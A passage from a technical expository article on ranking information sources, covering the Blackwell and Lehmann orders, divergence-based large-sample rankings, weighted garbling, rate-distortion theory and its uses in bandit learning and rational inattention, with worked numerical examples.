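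The ranking also depends on the prior. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical index can represent dominance under all priors at once. This is because a source that dominates another under every prior is also "more capable" than it, and the "more capable" order is partial, meaning it leaves some pairs of sources unranked.

### Which measures never reward added noise

Adding noise to the observations should at least never increase a measure of information. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, show how to check this without comparing every pair of experiments. They prove that a continuous and differentiable measure respects the Blackwell order if and only if it passes three tests. Relabeling the observations must not change it, and neither must splitting one observation into two that differ only in name. Replacing a small fraction of one observation's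 occurrences with another observation, at the same rate in every state, must not increase it.

These small replacements are enough because a series of them can produce any garbling. Suppose F is a garbling of E, and an instrument shows E's reading in black with probability 1 − t and F's garbled version of it in red with probability t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the instrument changes from E to F. Each small step replaces some black readings with red ones at rates that do not depend on the state, so the measure never rises as t increases.

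Some measures average a function of the posterior and subtract the function's value at the prior. Cheng and Kim recover the known result that such a measure respects the Blackwell order exactly when the function is convex. The measure is then the expected fall in a concave uncertainty function. All of DeGroot's measures, including mutual information, have this form and therefore respect the order.

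Fewer measures respect the Lehmann order, which compares sources only on decisions where higher states call for higher actions. Cheng and Kim prove that mutual information respects it under every prior that gives each state a positive probability. Residual variance, 1 − Σₛ q(s)², does not always respect it when there are three or more states. To respect the order, a measure must score news that the highest state has occurred as more informative to someone whose belief leaned towards lower states. Cheng and Kim compare the beliefs (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.85, 0.1), the second of which leans towards higher states. Residual variance scores the news by the squared distance between the old belief and certainty that the highest state has occurred. This is 1.355 for the first belief and 1.535 for the second, so residual variance wrongly scores the news as more informative to someone who held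 the second belief.

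## Which sources can be ranked when only some decisions count?

Blackwell's order ranks one source above another only if the first is at least as valuable in every decision problem. When only some problems count, the first source has to meet this condition in fewer of them, so every existing ranking still holds and new ones may appear. If only one problem counts, any two sources can be ranked by their value in that problem.

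Fixing the prior alone doesn't let us rank more pairs of sources because, as Bertschinger and Rauh showed, rescaling the utilities in each state has the same effect as changing the prior. We can rank more pairs if we limit the utilities or the number of actions, compare long series of readings instead of single ones, or require one source to provide only a share of the other's value.

### Higher states, higher actions

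Many decision problems are monotone, meaning that a higher state calls for a higher action. For example, a firm should build more capacity if demand will be higher. A source whose readings can be ordered has the monotone likelihood ratio property if, for any two states, the probability of a reading in the higher state divided by its probability in the lower state never falls as the reading rises. A higher reading then shifts the posterior towards higher states, so a monotone problem has an optimal rule that never takes a lower action after a higher reading.

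Suppose a mechanic has to locate a part on a rail. His gauge shows the part's position θ plus an error that is uniform over an interval centred on zero. He can choose from three gauges, with error intervals of width 1, 1.5 and 2. The third gauge is a garbling of the first, because he can imitate it by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to add ½ to the first gauge's reading or subtract ½ from it, which spreads the error evenly over an interval of width 2.

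The second gauge is not. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0, ½, 1 or 1½, and the mechanic has to say whether θ is a whole number.

| Width of error | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 62.5% |

With width 1, the whole-number positions spread the readings evenly from −½ to 1½, and the other two positions spread them evenly from 0 to 2, so any reading between 0 and 1½ is useless for this question. With width 1.5, the ranges for positions 0 and 1 overlap. Readings between ¼ and ¾ are twice as likely from a whole-number position, and readings between ¾ and 1¼ are twice as likely from one of the others. The second gauge, with the wider error, answers this question better, but only the first can distinguish position 0 from position 1 without error, so neither gauge ranks above the other.

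Lehmann (1988) used uniform errors to show that Blackwell's order can fail to compare two such gauges, as Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen note in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (2022). Lehmann's order excludes questions like the whole-number one, where the right answer switches back and forth as the part moves along the rail.

### Lehmann's accuracy condition

Let F(x | θ) be the probability that the first source gives a reading of at most x in state θ, and let G(y | θ) be the same for the second. For a given y, find the x with F(x | θ) = G(y | θ), so that both readings are at the same percentile. This x depends on θ. **The first source is more accurate than the second if, for every y, the matching x never falls as θ rises.**

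For uniform errors of width w and v, the matching reading is

x = (1 − w/v) θ + (w/v) y,

for any y that can occur in state θ. It rises with θ if w is less than v. With widths 1 and 1.5, for example, x = θ/3 + 2y/3. The narrower gauge is always the more accurate, so Lehmann's order ranks all three.

Running the matching backwards shows why accuracy helps. A reading x on the gauge of width 1 corresponds to y = 1.5x − 0.5θ on the gauge of width 1.5. The mechanic cannot work out y because he does not know θ, but he knows that, for a given x, y falls as θ rises. If the owner of the wider gauge takes higher actions after higher readings, an exact imitation of him would take lower actions in higher states, which is the wrong direction in a monotone problem. In such a problem, some single action is at least as good as that imitation in every state, and the mechanic can take it without knowing θ.

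For example, suppose the owner of the wider gauge reports y as his estimate of θ, and his loss is the squared error. To imitate him exactly, the mechanic would have to report 1.5x − 0.5θ, which falls on the same side of θ as x. The mechanic does better by reporting x, because his error is then x − θ, while the other owner's is y − θ = 1.5(x − θ).

Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, uses this argument to describe accuracy in terms of noise. In an ordinary garbling, the noise cannot depend on the state. Kim allows it to, provided that it tends to give lower readings in higher states, as 1.5x − 0.5θ does. Without that condition, noise could turn any source into any other, so the definition could not distinguish between them. If the first source has the monotone likelihood ratio property, it is more accurate than the second exactly when noise of Kim's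 kind can produce the second from the first. Without the property, a source can rank above another in Blackwell's order and still not be more accurate.

Lehmann's order also ranks the two gauges in Blackwell's 1951 example. The strong gauge points left with probabilities 0, ½ and 1 in the three states, and the weak, nearly useless one with probabilities ½ − ε, ½ and ½ + 2ε. Suppose the owner of the strong gauge says "left" with probability ½ + 2ε when it points left and ½ − 2ε when it points right. He then says "left" with probabilities ½ − 2ε, ½ and ½ + 2ε in the three states. This matches the weak gauge except in the lowest state, where he says "left" less often, which is an improvement whenever "left" calls for the higher action. The bet that favoured the weak gauge was not monotone, because it paid 2 in the middle state and lost 1 in the other two.

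Di Tillio and colleagues give a general test, for three states, of whether a source with two readings and the monotone likelihood ratio property is better than another source. For each reading of the other source, they divide its probability in the second state by its probability in the first, and its probability in the third by its probability in the second. The two-reading source is better in every monotone problem exactly when each of these ratios lies between the corresponding ratios for its own two readings. The strong gauge passes this test for every possible ε. If the two-reading source lacks the property, it ranks above only its own garblings, as in Blackwell's order.

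Kim reports Jewitt's result that, under the monotone likelihood ratio property, one source is more accurate than another exactly when it ranks above it in Blackwell's order for every pair of states taken separately. For example, if the part is at one of two positions a distance d apart, a position gauge with error width w identifies the position with probability d/w (or always, if d is larger than w) and otherwise gives no information, so a narrower error is better for every pair. But the garbling may have to differ from pair to pair, as with widths 1 and 1.5, where no single garbling works for all positions. Jewitt's result also implies that with only two states, Lehmann's order adds no rankings to Blackwell's, so the faulty lamp and gauge M from the earlier sections remain unranked.

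### Which problems count as monotone

Lehmann's theorem covers utilities that have a single peak in each state, with the peak moving up as the state rises. Economists more often assume single crossing: if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one in some state, it is also at least as good in every higher state. Neither assumption implies the other. Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* covers both with a weaker condition. It requires the higher action to remain at least as good as the lower one in higher states only if, in the original state, it is at least as good as the lower action and every action between them.

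A firm's choice of plant capacity illustrates the difference. The firm's product sells for 1 per unit, and each unit of capacity costs 0.1. Producing a unit of the product costs 0.1 if demand is 10 and 0.8 if demand is 12.

| Capacity | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 6.0 | −0.6 |

The best capacity rises with demand, from 10 to 12. But single crossing fails, because a capacity of 30 is better than 7 when demand is 10 and worse when demand is 12. Quah and Strulovici's condition does not apply to this pair, because when demand is 10, the intermediate capacity of 10 is better than 30.

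They prove that if the less accurate of two sources has the monotone likelihood ratio property, the more accurate one is worth at least as much in every problem that meets their condition, whatever the prior. A converse holds when there are two states and two actions, and each action is better in a different state. In that case, if one source has the property but is not more accurate than a second, some prior makes the second worth more.

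The theorem also applies to decisions made for a group. Suppose a manager divides investors' pooled money between a safe and a risky asset, and invests more in the risky one after a higher reading. With a more accurate source, she can adopt a new rule that makes every investor at least as well off in expectation, even if the investors differ in their priors and attitudes to risk.

Athey and Levin add a restriction and also fix the prior. In one version, as Kim describes their work, the gain from moving to a higher action must grow with the state. Changing the prior can take a problem out of this class, because it has the same effect as rescaling the utilities in each state. Suppose the gain is 2 in a low state and 3 in a high one. Multiplying the utilities by 3 in the low state and 1 in the high one changes the gains to 6 and 3. Both remain positive, so single crossing still holds, but the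 gain no longer grows with the state. Fixing the prior can therefore produce rankings that would not hold for all priors, but these rankings don't help someone who does not know the prior or has to serve people with different ones.

Kim extends the theory to actions that are not single numbers, such as a monopolist's menu of quantities and prices. Di Tillio and colleagues object that in a 2021 draft of Kim's paper, which decision problems count depends on which two sources are being compared, so the ranking need not be transitive. The published theorem still defines a monotone problem partly by how the best action responds to a source's readings.

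### Few actions

We can also count only problems with at most k actions. A source that ranks above another for k actions also does so for any smaller number, but not necessarily for a larger one. For the machine with three faults, one instrument was at least as good as the other in every choice between two actions, but not in the choice among three repairs.

If F is not a garbling of E, the proof of Blackwell's theorem shows how to construct a problem in which F is worth more than E, with one action for each reading of F. So if F has k readings, problems with k actions are enough to decide whether E ranks above F. If F has only two readings, choices between two actions are enough, however many states there are.

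With two states, two actions are always enough. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves this by splitting any decision into separate bets. Suppose the mechanic gains 1 from the right repair and 0 from the wrong one, and he can also replace the whole part for a sure gain of 0.7. Let q be the probability of an even state. He prefers repair B when q is below 0.3, replacement when q is between 0.3 and 0.7, and repair A when q is above 0.7. The highest expected utility is

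max(1 − q, 0.7, q) = q + max(0.7 − q, 0) + max(0.3 − q, 0).

The right-hand side is the utility of always choosing repair A, plus the values of two optional bets, one worth taking when q is below 0.7 and the other when q is below 0.3. The first term has the same average for every source because posteriors average to the prior. So a source that is at least as good as another for each bet is also at least as good for the choice among the three actions. The method works for any number of actions because, with two states, the regions where each action is best lie one after another along a line. With three states, the regions lie in a triangle, where three of them can meet at a point, as they did for the three repairs.

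Börgers also shortens the area test for two states by comparing the two areas only at the posteriors of the supposedly better source. Gauge M's posteriors are 1/7, 1/2 and 6/7. Its area equals gauge N's at all three, so M ranks above N.

### Many readings instead of one

In 1951 Blackwell asked whether one source must rank above another if two independent readings of the first rank above two independent readings of the second. The faulty lamp and the intermittent gauge from the previous section provide a counterexample if the gauge is now blank 60 per cent of the time and otherwise right. A guess based on one reading of the gauge is right 70 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the lamp, so the gauge does not rank above the lamp.

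To imitate the lamp, the owner of the gauge has to make up a series of colours whenever all his readings are blank. Because he doesn't know the state then, he can't make up any series more often than the lamp produces it in the state where it is rarer. He can therefore imitate the lamp if and only if the probability of all blanks is at most the sum of these smaller probabilities over all series.

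| Readings | All blank | Limit | Does the gauge rank above the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.208 | No |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.208 | Yes |

The ranking appears at two readings, disappears at three and returns for good at four.

Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2021) asked when one source ranks above another for every sufficiently large number of readings. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, describe their answer for two states. It uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how different a source's readings are in the two states. The divergence of order α is

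1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σₓ p(x | 1)^α p(x | 2)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ p(x | 1) log₂ [p(x | 1) / p(x | 2)]. Rényi divergences add up over independent readings, and garbling cannot increase them. A source that ranks above another in large samples must therefore have divergences at least as high at every positive order, whichever state comes first in the formula. Mu and colleagues proved that, apart from certain ties, strictly higher divergences also guarantee this ranking when the likelihood ratios are bounded.

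This test ranks M and the faulty lamp, which are unranked when each gives one reading.

| Order | Faulty lamp | Gauge M |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 2.58 |

M's divergence is higher at every positive order, and both sources are symmetric between the two states, so a large enough number of readings from M is better for every decision than the same number from the lamp. Three readings are too few, since a guess from three is right 87.8 per cent of the time with M and 89.6 per cent with the lamp.

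For more than two states, Mu and colleagues conjectured that a similar set of conditions is enough. These conditions compare averages of powers of the likelihood ratios, along with the Kullback–Leibler divergences. Liu gives a counterexample with three states in a single-author preprint, and he has checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Sources E and F each have two readings, and their second readings have these probabilities.

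| State | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/15 |

Liu shows that E passes all the conjectured conditions against F, but that no number of readings from E ranks above the same number from F. In the proof, Liu divides each reading's probabilities in states 1 and 2 by its probability in state 0 to get a point in the plane. E's two readings give (2/5, 8/5) and (8/5, 2/5), and F's second reading gives (6/5, 8/15). For all three points, the product of the coordinates is 16/25.

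The coordinates of a series of n readings are the products of the individual readings' coordinates. Every such series from E lies on the curve xy = (16/25)ⁿ, and so does the series in which F gives its second reading n times. If F's series were a garbling of E's, this F point would be a weighted average of E's points. An average of different points on the curve lies above it, so the F point would have to coincide with one of E's. Its first coordinate is 6ⁿ/5ⁿ, while E's first coordinates are all powers of 2 divided by 5ⁿ. Since 6ⁿ is divisible by 3, it is never a power of 2, so F's series is not a garbling of E's for any n.

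The argument works only if the products are exactly equal, and a small change to F's probabilities would break that equality. It shows that the conjecture does not hold for all pairs, but the conditions might still be enough for pairs without this equality.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong

These comparisons fix the number of readings in advance, but a decision-maker can often look at the evidence so far and choose whether to continue. Li and Liu illustrate this with someone who buys labels to decide between two equally likely states. In a crowd pool, each label is right with probability 0.75. In an expert pool, 90 per cent of labels are blank and the rest are right with probability 0.999. The table gives the probability that the final decision is wrong.

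| | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly twenty labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Twenty labels on average, with a choice of when to stop | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

With exactly twenty labels, the expert pool returns only blanks 12 per cent of the time, and the buyer then has to guess. If she can choose when to stop, she keeps buying until the evidence favours one state strongly enough. After a run of blanks, she buys more labels instead of guessing. The important quantity is then the average evidence per label, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.79 bits for the crowd pool and 0.99 bits for the expert pool.

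Li and Liu prove that this holds for all decisions. They define one order for a decision-maker with a limit on the expected number of readings, and another for a decision-maker who pays a small cost per reading. Suppose that no reading rules out any state, that the evidence in a reading has finite variance, and that no divergences tie. Then one source ranks above another in both orders exactly when its Kullback–Leibler divergence is higher for every ordered pair of states. In the first order, the same threshold for the limit applies to every decision problem.

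Divergences of the other orders no longer matter, so more pairs of sources have a ranking than in the large-sample order of Mu and colleagues, which does not rank the two pools. Moscarini and Smith (2002) showed that, for a fixed decision between two states, the ranking at large fixed sample sizes depends on how fast the probability of error falls. Each extra label eventually multiplies that probability by about 0.87 in the crowd pool and 0.91 in the expert pool, so the crowd pool ranks higher.

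Classical results on sequential testing imply that higher divergences are necessary. A source that supplies evidence for state i against state j more slowly needs more readings in state i to reach the same accuracy. It is therefore worse for a decision that depends on telling i from j when state i is very likely beforehand. To prove that higher divergences are enough, Li and Liu show how to imitate any stopping rule for one source with a stopping rule for the other. For the two pools, the imitation needs about 80 expert labels for every 100 crowd labels, plus some extra labels. The number of extra labels grows only with the square root of the number being imitated, so the saving eventually outweighs them.

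### A guaranteed share of the value

A buyer who must be ready for any single decision might still accept a source that is never much worse than another. In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2026) measure the share of the other source's benefit that such a source guarantees, where benefit means the gain in expected utility over having no information.

They first multiply the probability of each reading x by a weight γ(x) that does not depend on the state, chosen so that the probabilities still sum to 1 in every state. If an ordinary garbling of the reweighted source E gives F, then F is a weighted garbling of E. Its size is the smallest possible value of the largest weight. **Kim and Obara prove that if the size is β, E provides at least 1/β of F's benefit in every decision problem, and that no larger fraction is guaranteed.**

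For example, gauge M points left, to the middle and right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. Weighting its left and right readings by 1.2 and its middle reading by 0.533 changes the probabilities in state 1 to 0.72, 0.16 and 0.12. Tossing a coin whenever the gauge points to the middle then gives the right answer with probability 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the same as the faulty lamp. The size is 1.2, so M always provides at least 1/1.2, or five sixths, of the lamp's benefit. The worst case is guessing the state, where M improves the chance of being right by 0.25 and the lamp improves it by 0.30.

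The guarantee holds because the owner of M can ignore the middle reading at random, five times in nine. He then keeps five sixths of his readings in each state, and those are as good as readings from the lamp. When he ignores a reading, he does as well as someone with no information.

The lamp guarantees no share of M's benefit, because it is worth nothing for the bet at four to one, while M is worth 0.1. Kim and Obara show that, when sources have finitely many readings, one source guarantees a positive share of another's benefit exactly when the smallest convex region containing its posteriors also contains the other's. With two states, only the most extreme posteriors need to be compared. The lamp's are 0.2 and 0.8, and M's, 1/7 and 6/7, fall outside that range.

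Extreme posteriors also matter most to someone who can wait, because that person can hold off after weak readings and act when a strong one arrives. Kim and Obara consider a state that changes at random over time and a decision-maker who can take a free reading in each period but has to make one irreversible choice before a deadline. If a source guarantees a positive share of another's benefit, it is at least as good in all these problems once the deadline is far enough away, provided the initial belief meets a regularity condition.

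### Orders with both a value form and a noise form

Blackwell's theorem describes one order of sources in two ways, by their value in decisions and by the noise that turns one source into another. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, determine which other orders have two such descriptions. The value description uses a class of functions of the posterior, and the better source has the higher average for every function in the class. The information description uses a class of permitted changes in belief, and applying one of them to the worse source's posteriors gives the better source's posteriors. For Blackwell's order, the functions are the convex ones, and the permitted changes are those that leave the average belief the same. Adding noise to the better source reverses such a change.

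**An order has both forms exactly when it has a value form whose class of functions is closed under taking the maximum.** That is, if two functions belong to the class, so does the function equal to the larger of the two at each belief. In terms of decisions, if two problems belong to the class, so does the problem of seeing the evidence and then choosing which of the two to face.

Monotone problems fail this test, as the earlier example of a bet that pays off only in the middle of three states shows. A problem whose only action is to accept the bet is trivially monotone, and so is one whose only action is to decline. But choosing between these two problems after seeing the evidence is the same as deciding whether to take the bet, and that problem is not monotone.

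The same argument applies to any order weaker than Blackwell's if people update by Bayes' rule. The value of a problem with a single action is linear in the posterior, and under Bayes' rule the class has to include all such problems. Maximums of linear functions generate every convex function, so the class has to cover every decision problem. Yang and Yang conclude that an order with both forms must be at least as demanding as Blackwell's. This is consistent with Kim's account of accuracy as noise, because Kim's noise depends on the true state as well as the reading, so it is not a rule for changing one belief into another.

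The failure also affects people who have several sources and choose one after they learn which decision they face. *Complementary Information Sources* shows that if, for every unrestricted decision, the better of two sources is at least as good as a third, then some fixed lottery between the two ranks above the third in Blackwell's order, as long as the lottery reveals which source it picked. For monotone decisions, the paper gives a four-state example in which one of the two sources is always at least as good as the third, but no fixed lottery between them is. The lottery result holds again if the chosen source has to serve several monotone decisions at once.

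Stricter orders can have both forms. Yang and Yang describe a doctor who may tell an insurer anything about a patient that does not change the insurer's belief about a genetic risk. One permitted disclosure followed by another is also permitted, and Yang and Yang prove that this property corresponds to closure under maximums. The resulting order ranks one set of disclosures above another only if the doctor could move from the second to the first without revealing anything more about the genetic risk.

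## How much loss does each bit of information save?

Suppose the mechanic knows which decision he faces and will accept some wrong repairs if that lets him keep less information. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between state and action that allows an expected loss of at most D:

R(D) = min I(S;A), over all rules p(a | s) with Σ p(s) p(a | s) ℓ(s, a) ≤ D.

Shannon (1959) introduced this function for messages in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*. The loss, or distortion, is the harm done when one letter arrives as another. He showed that if the receiver can tolerate an average distortion of D, the source effectively produces only R(D) bits per letter. Stratonovich studied the same trade-off from the decision-maker's side in the 1960s. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) defines his value of information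 as the highest expected utility possible when I(S;A) may not exceed a given number of bits. The two functions describe the same curve, since Shannon's gives the bits needed for a given loss and Stratonovich's gives the best result for a given number of bits.

### The best rule at a given price

To find points on the curve, we can put a price β on loss and minimise I(S;A) + β × (expected loss). Written out, the mutual information is

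I(S;A) = Σ p(s) p(a | s) log [p(a | s) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the overall frequency of action a. Suppose we replace p(a) with some other set of frequencies q(a). This raises the sum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(a) from q(a), which is never negative. We can therefore minimise over q as well as over the rule, and the best q will equal p(a).

With q fixed, each state is a separate problem. Let Z(s) = Σₐ q(a) exp(−βℓ(s, a)) and let r(a | s) = q(a) exp(−βℓ(s, a)) / Z(s). The contribution of state s, apart from its probability, is then

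Σₐ p(a | s) log [p(a | s) / r(a | s)] − log Z(s).

The sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when p(a | s) = r(a | s). **The best rule is therefore p(a | s) = p(a) exp(−βℓ(s, a)) / Z(s).** It starts from the overall frequency of each action and reduces the probability of actions with high loss in the current state.

The parameter β is the slope of the curve with its sign reversed. Removing one more unit of expected loss takes β units of information, so one more unit of information reduces expected loss by 1/β. With natural logarithms, the unit of information is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

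On the four-state machine, the two repairs are equally frequent by symmetry, and the rule picks the wrong one with probability D = 1 / (1 + exp β). The action then carries

R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

| Expected loss D | Bits needed | Price of loss, in bits per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 3.17 |
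| 0.01 | 0.919 | 6.63 |
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |

The first 0.278 bits cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, and removing the remaining 0.2 takes another 0.722 bits. The faulty lamp lies exactly on this curve, since it carries 0.278 bits and leaves a loss of 0.2. Gauge M lies off the curve because it carries 0.286 bits and leaves a loss of 0.25, for which 0.189 bits would be enough. The extra bits indicate how strong the evidence is, which doesn't affect the choice of repair.

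Other decisions have differently shaped curves. If the state is a normally distributed number with variance σ² and the loss is the squared error of an estimate, then R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D) for D up to σ². Each bit then divides the remaining loss by four.

### Computing the curve

The formula for the best rule contains p(a), which itself depends on the rule. Blahut and Arimoto published an algorithm in 1972 that gets round this by alternating between two steps:

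1. Compute each action's overall frequency, q(a) = Σₛ p(s) p(a | s).
2. Replace the rule with p(a | s) = q(a) exp(−βℓ(s, a)) / Z(s).

Each step minimises the total over one set of quantities while the other stays fixed, so the total never rises. Since the problem is convex, the rules approach a global minimum, provided every action starts with a positive probability. For example, suppose the mechanic sets β = ln 9, the value that corresponds to a loss of 0.1, and starts by guessing that repair A should make up 80 per cent of repairs.

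| Round | Frequency of repair A | Repair A in even states | Repair A in odd states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.941 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.918 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 0.907 | 0.107 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

*An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (Kamatsuka, 2022) adapts the alternating method to Stratonovich's problem and to other measures of information. One use is in privacy, where the goal is to release data that is as useful as possible while limiting how much it reveals.

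### Reaching the curve takes many decisions

Suppose the mechanic inspects ten machines and leaves a note for a colleague who will repair them. He reports the parity of each of eight machines, so the colleague has to guess for the other two. This takes 0.8 bits per machine and gives an average loss of 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. On the curve, the same loss needs only 0.531 bits per machine. The note takes more bits than necessary because it also identifies which repairs are guesses, and the colleague has no use for that.

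A note that covers several machines at once can spread the errors so that nobody knows where they are. For three machines, the mechanic can write down just the majority parity, and the colleague then treats all three alike. For seven machines, a better scheme is the Hamming code from coding theory, a list of 16 patterns of seven parities. Every possible pattern either is on the list or differs in one place from exactly one pattern on it. The mechanic names the nearest listed pattern, which takes four bits and causes at most one wrong repair in seven.

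| Note | Bits per machine | Average loss | Bits required by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of eight machines in ten | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| Majority of three | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| Nearest of 16 patterns for seven | 0.571 | 0.125 | 0.456 |

If he uses the Hamming code for four fifths of the machines and reports the rest in full, he sends 0.657 bits per machine and the loss is 0.1.

A counting argument shows that longer blocks come closer to the curve. For n machines there are 2ⁿ patterns of parities. Each list of repairs is wrong on at most a tenth of the machines for only about 2^(0.469n) of these patterns. The mechanic therefore needs about 2^(0.531n) lists to cover nearly all the patterns, and naming one of them takes 0.531n bits. By Shannon's theorem, only slightly more lists than this are enough when n is large.

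For a single machine, the result depends on what the limit on bits applies to. Stratonovich distinguished three cases, which Belavkin describes. The limit can apply to the logarithm of the number of different actions, to the entropy of an action chosen by a fixed rule, or to mutual information, with random rules allowed. Suppose the limit is 0.811 bits.

| Limited quantity | Smallest expected loss |
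|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of actions | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the action, fixed rule | 0.25 |
| Mutual information, random rules allowed | 0.029 |

In the first case, the mechanic can use only one repair. In the second, he can make repair B in state 1 and repair A in the other three states, which fails only in state 3. In the third, he makes the right repair 97.1 per cent of the time in every state. Stratonovich proved that the three limits become equivalent for long blocks.

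Randomness is therefore useful here, although it never improves a choice when information is unrestricted. *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels* (2010) shows that random rules of the exponential form are optimal under a limit on mutual information, and that deterministic rules can be strictly worse. But if the mechanic writes a note about a single machine, random errors save him nothing, because the note must still be one of two words. They help only if a less accurate instrument costs less, in which case a single reading can lie on the curve, as the lamp's does.

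Restrictions on the rule can also keep a long series of decisions from reaching the curve. In *Rate vs. Fidelity for the Binary Source*, Lloyd (1977) considers deliberately introducing errors into a stream of random binary digits to make it easier to compress. If the errors follow the same fixed rule at every position, the stream cannot reach the curve. If each error can depend only on digits that have already arrived, a stricter bound applies. One of Lloyd's rules changes every isolated 0 into a 1. This alters one digit in eight and leaves about 0.70 bits per digit, whereas the curve allows 0.456.

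### When the observation is noisy

If the mechanic sees only an observation X, his rule can depend only on x, so we write it as p(a | x). His expected loss is Σ p(x) p(a | x) L(a | x), where L(a | x) is the expected loss of action a after observation x. The problem has the same form as before, with X in place of the state and L in place of ℓ, so the best rule is p(a | x) = p(a) exp(−βL(a | x)) / Z(x). Information theorists call this problem indirect rate-distortion.

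With the faulty lamp, L is 0.2 for the repair that matches the colour and 0.8 for the other. A mechanic who goes against the colour a fraction e of the time has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.6e, and his action carries 1 − h(e) bits about the colour. A loss of 0.26 therefore takes 0.531 bits, and a loss of 0.2 takes one bit. Only 0.278 of that one bit is about the machine's state. The other 0.722 bits describe the lamp's errors, but he has to keep them because he can't tell which colours are wrong.

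At the smallest achievable loss, the rule may use only optimal actions, so this end of the curve measures how much information a perfect decision requires, which Polani and colleagues call relevant information. It can be lower than the entropy of the coarsest decision-sufficient note when several actions tie for best. On the machine with three equally likely faults, where each action works against two of them, merging two faults gives a note with an entropy of 0.918 bits. If the mechanic instead chooses at random between the two actions that work, each action occurs a third of the time, and his action carries log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 bits about the fault. By coding many machines together, he can approach this figure per machine with no wrong repairs.

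Tishby and colleagues' information bottleneck looks similar but starts from a variable to predict instead of a loss. It chooses a summary T of the observation X that minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where Y is the variable to predict. Sledge and Príncipe (2022) describe it as a special case of Stratonovich's criterion in *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The bottleneck amounts to rate-distortion for a forecaster who reports probabilities for Y and is scored by logarithmic loss.

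The choice of Y therefore matters a great deal. If Y is the full state of the four-state machine, a note of the parity scores no higher than a note of whether the state is above 1, even though the second note is useless for choosing the repair. Even if Y is the parity, a summary scores higher under the bottleneck if it distinguishes two green readings from three, although both call for repair A.

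### Deciding what to learn

Rate-distortion theory can also set a goal for learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs, usually with the goal of finding the best arm. Thompson sampling pursues this goal by choosing each arm with the current probability that it is the best, but it can keep trying new arms for a very long time. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, propose looking for an arm that is nearly as good as the best and takes less information to identify.

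For example, suppose the average payoffs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best arm takes about 10 bits if there are a thousand arms and 20 bits if there are a million. The learner could instead number the arms and look for the first one whose average payoff is above 0.9. Identifying that arm takes about 4.7 bits, however many arms there are.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the learner compute its own target in each round with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The unknown payoffs play the part of the state, and the loss is the squared difference between the best arm's average payoff and the chosen arm's. The learner then chooses each arm with the probability that it is the target. Regret is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Over T rounds, its expected value is at most

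2√(ΓTI) + 2Tε.

I is how much information about the payoffs is needed to identify a target, and ε is the target's root-mean-square shortfall from the best arm. Γ is an upper limit on the learner's squared shortfall per unit of information gained. The bound requires β = T/Γ and holds for every target, including ones much simpler than the best arm.

The first term comes from learning the target, and the second from accepting a target that falls short of the optimum. The first grows with √T and the second with T, so a learner with more rounds ahead should aim for a more demanding target, and the required β rises with T.

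In simulations with independent arms, a β close to zero made the learner choose almost at random, and a very large β made it behave like Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it found the best arm in fewer rounds than Thompson sampling. Adjusting β during learning helped markedly when each reward was either 0 or 1, but only slightly when rewards were normally distributed. Sledge and Príncipe object that choosing each arm in proportion to its probability of being the target is not the best way to explore.

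### Attention as something people pay for

Economists use the same mathematics to explain why people overlook available information. Christopher Sims proposed in 1998 and 2003 that people choose what to learn, and that mutual information measures the attention this takes. His 2003 model limits the number of bits a person can process. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* replaces this limit with a penalty of λ per unit of information, so the decision-maker maximises expected utility minus λI(S;A).

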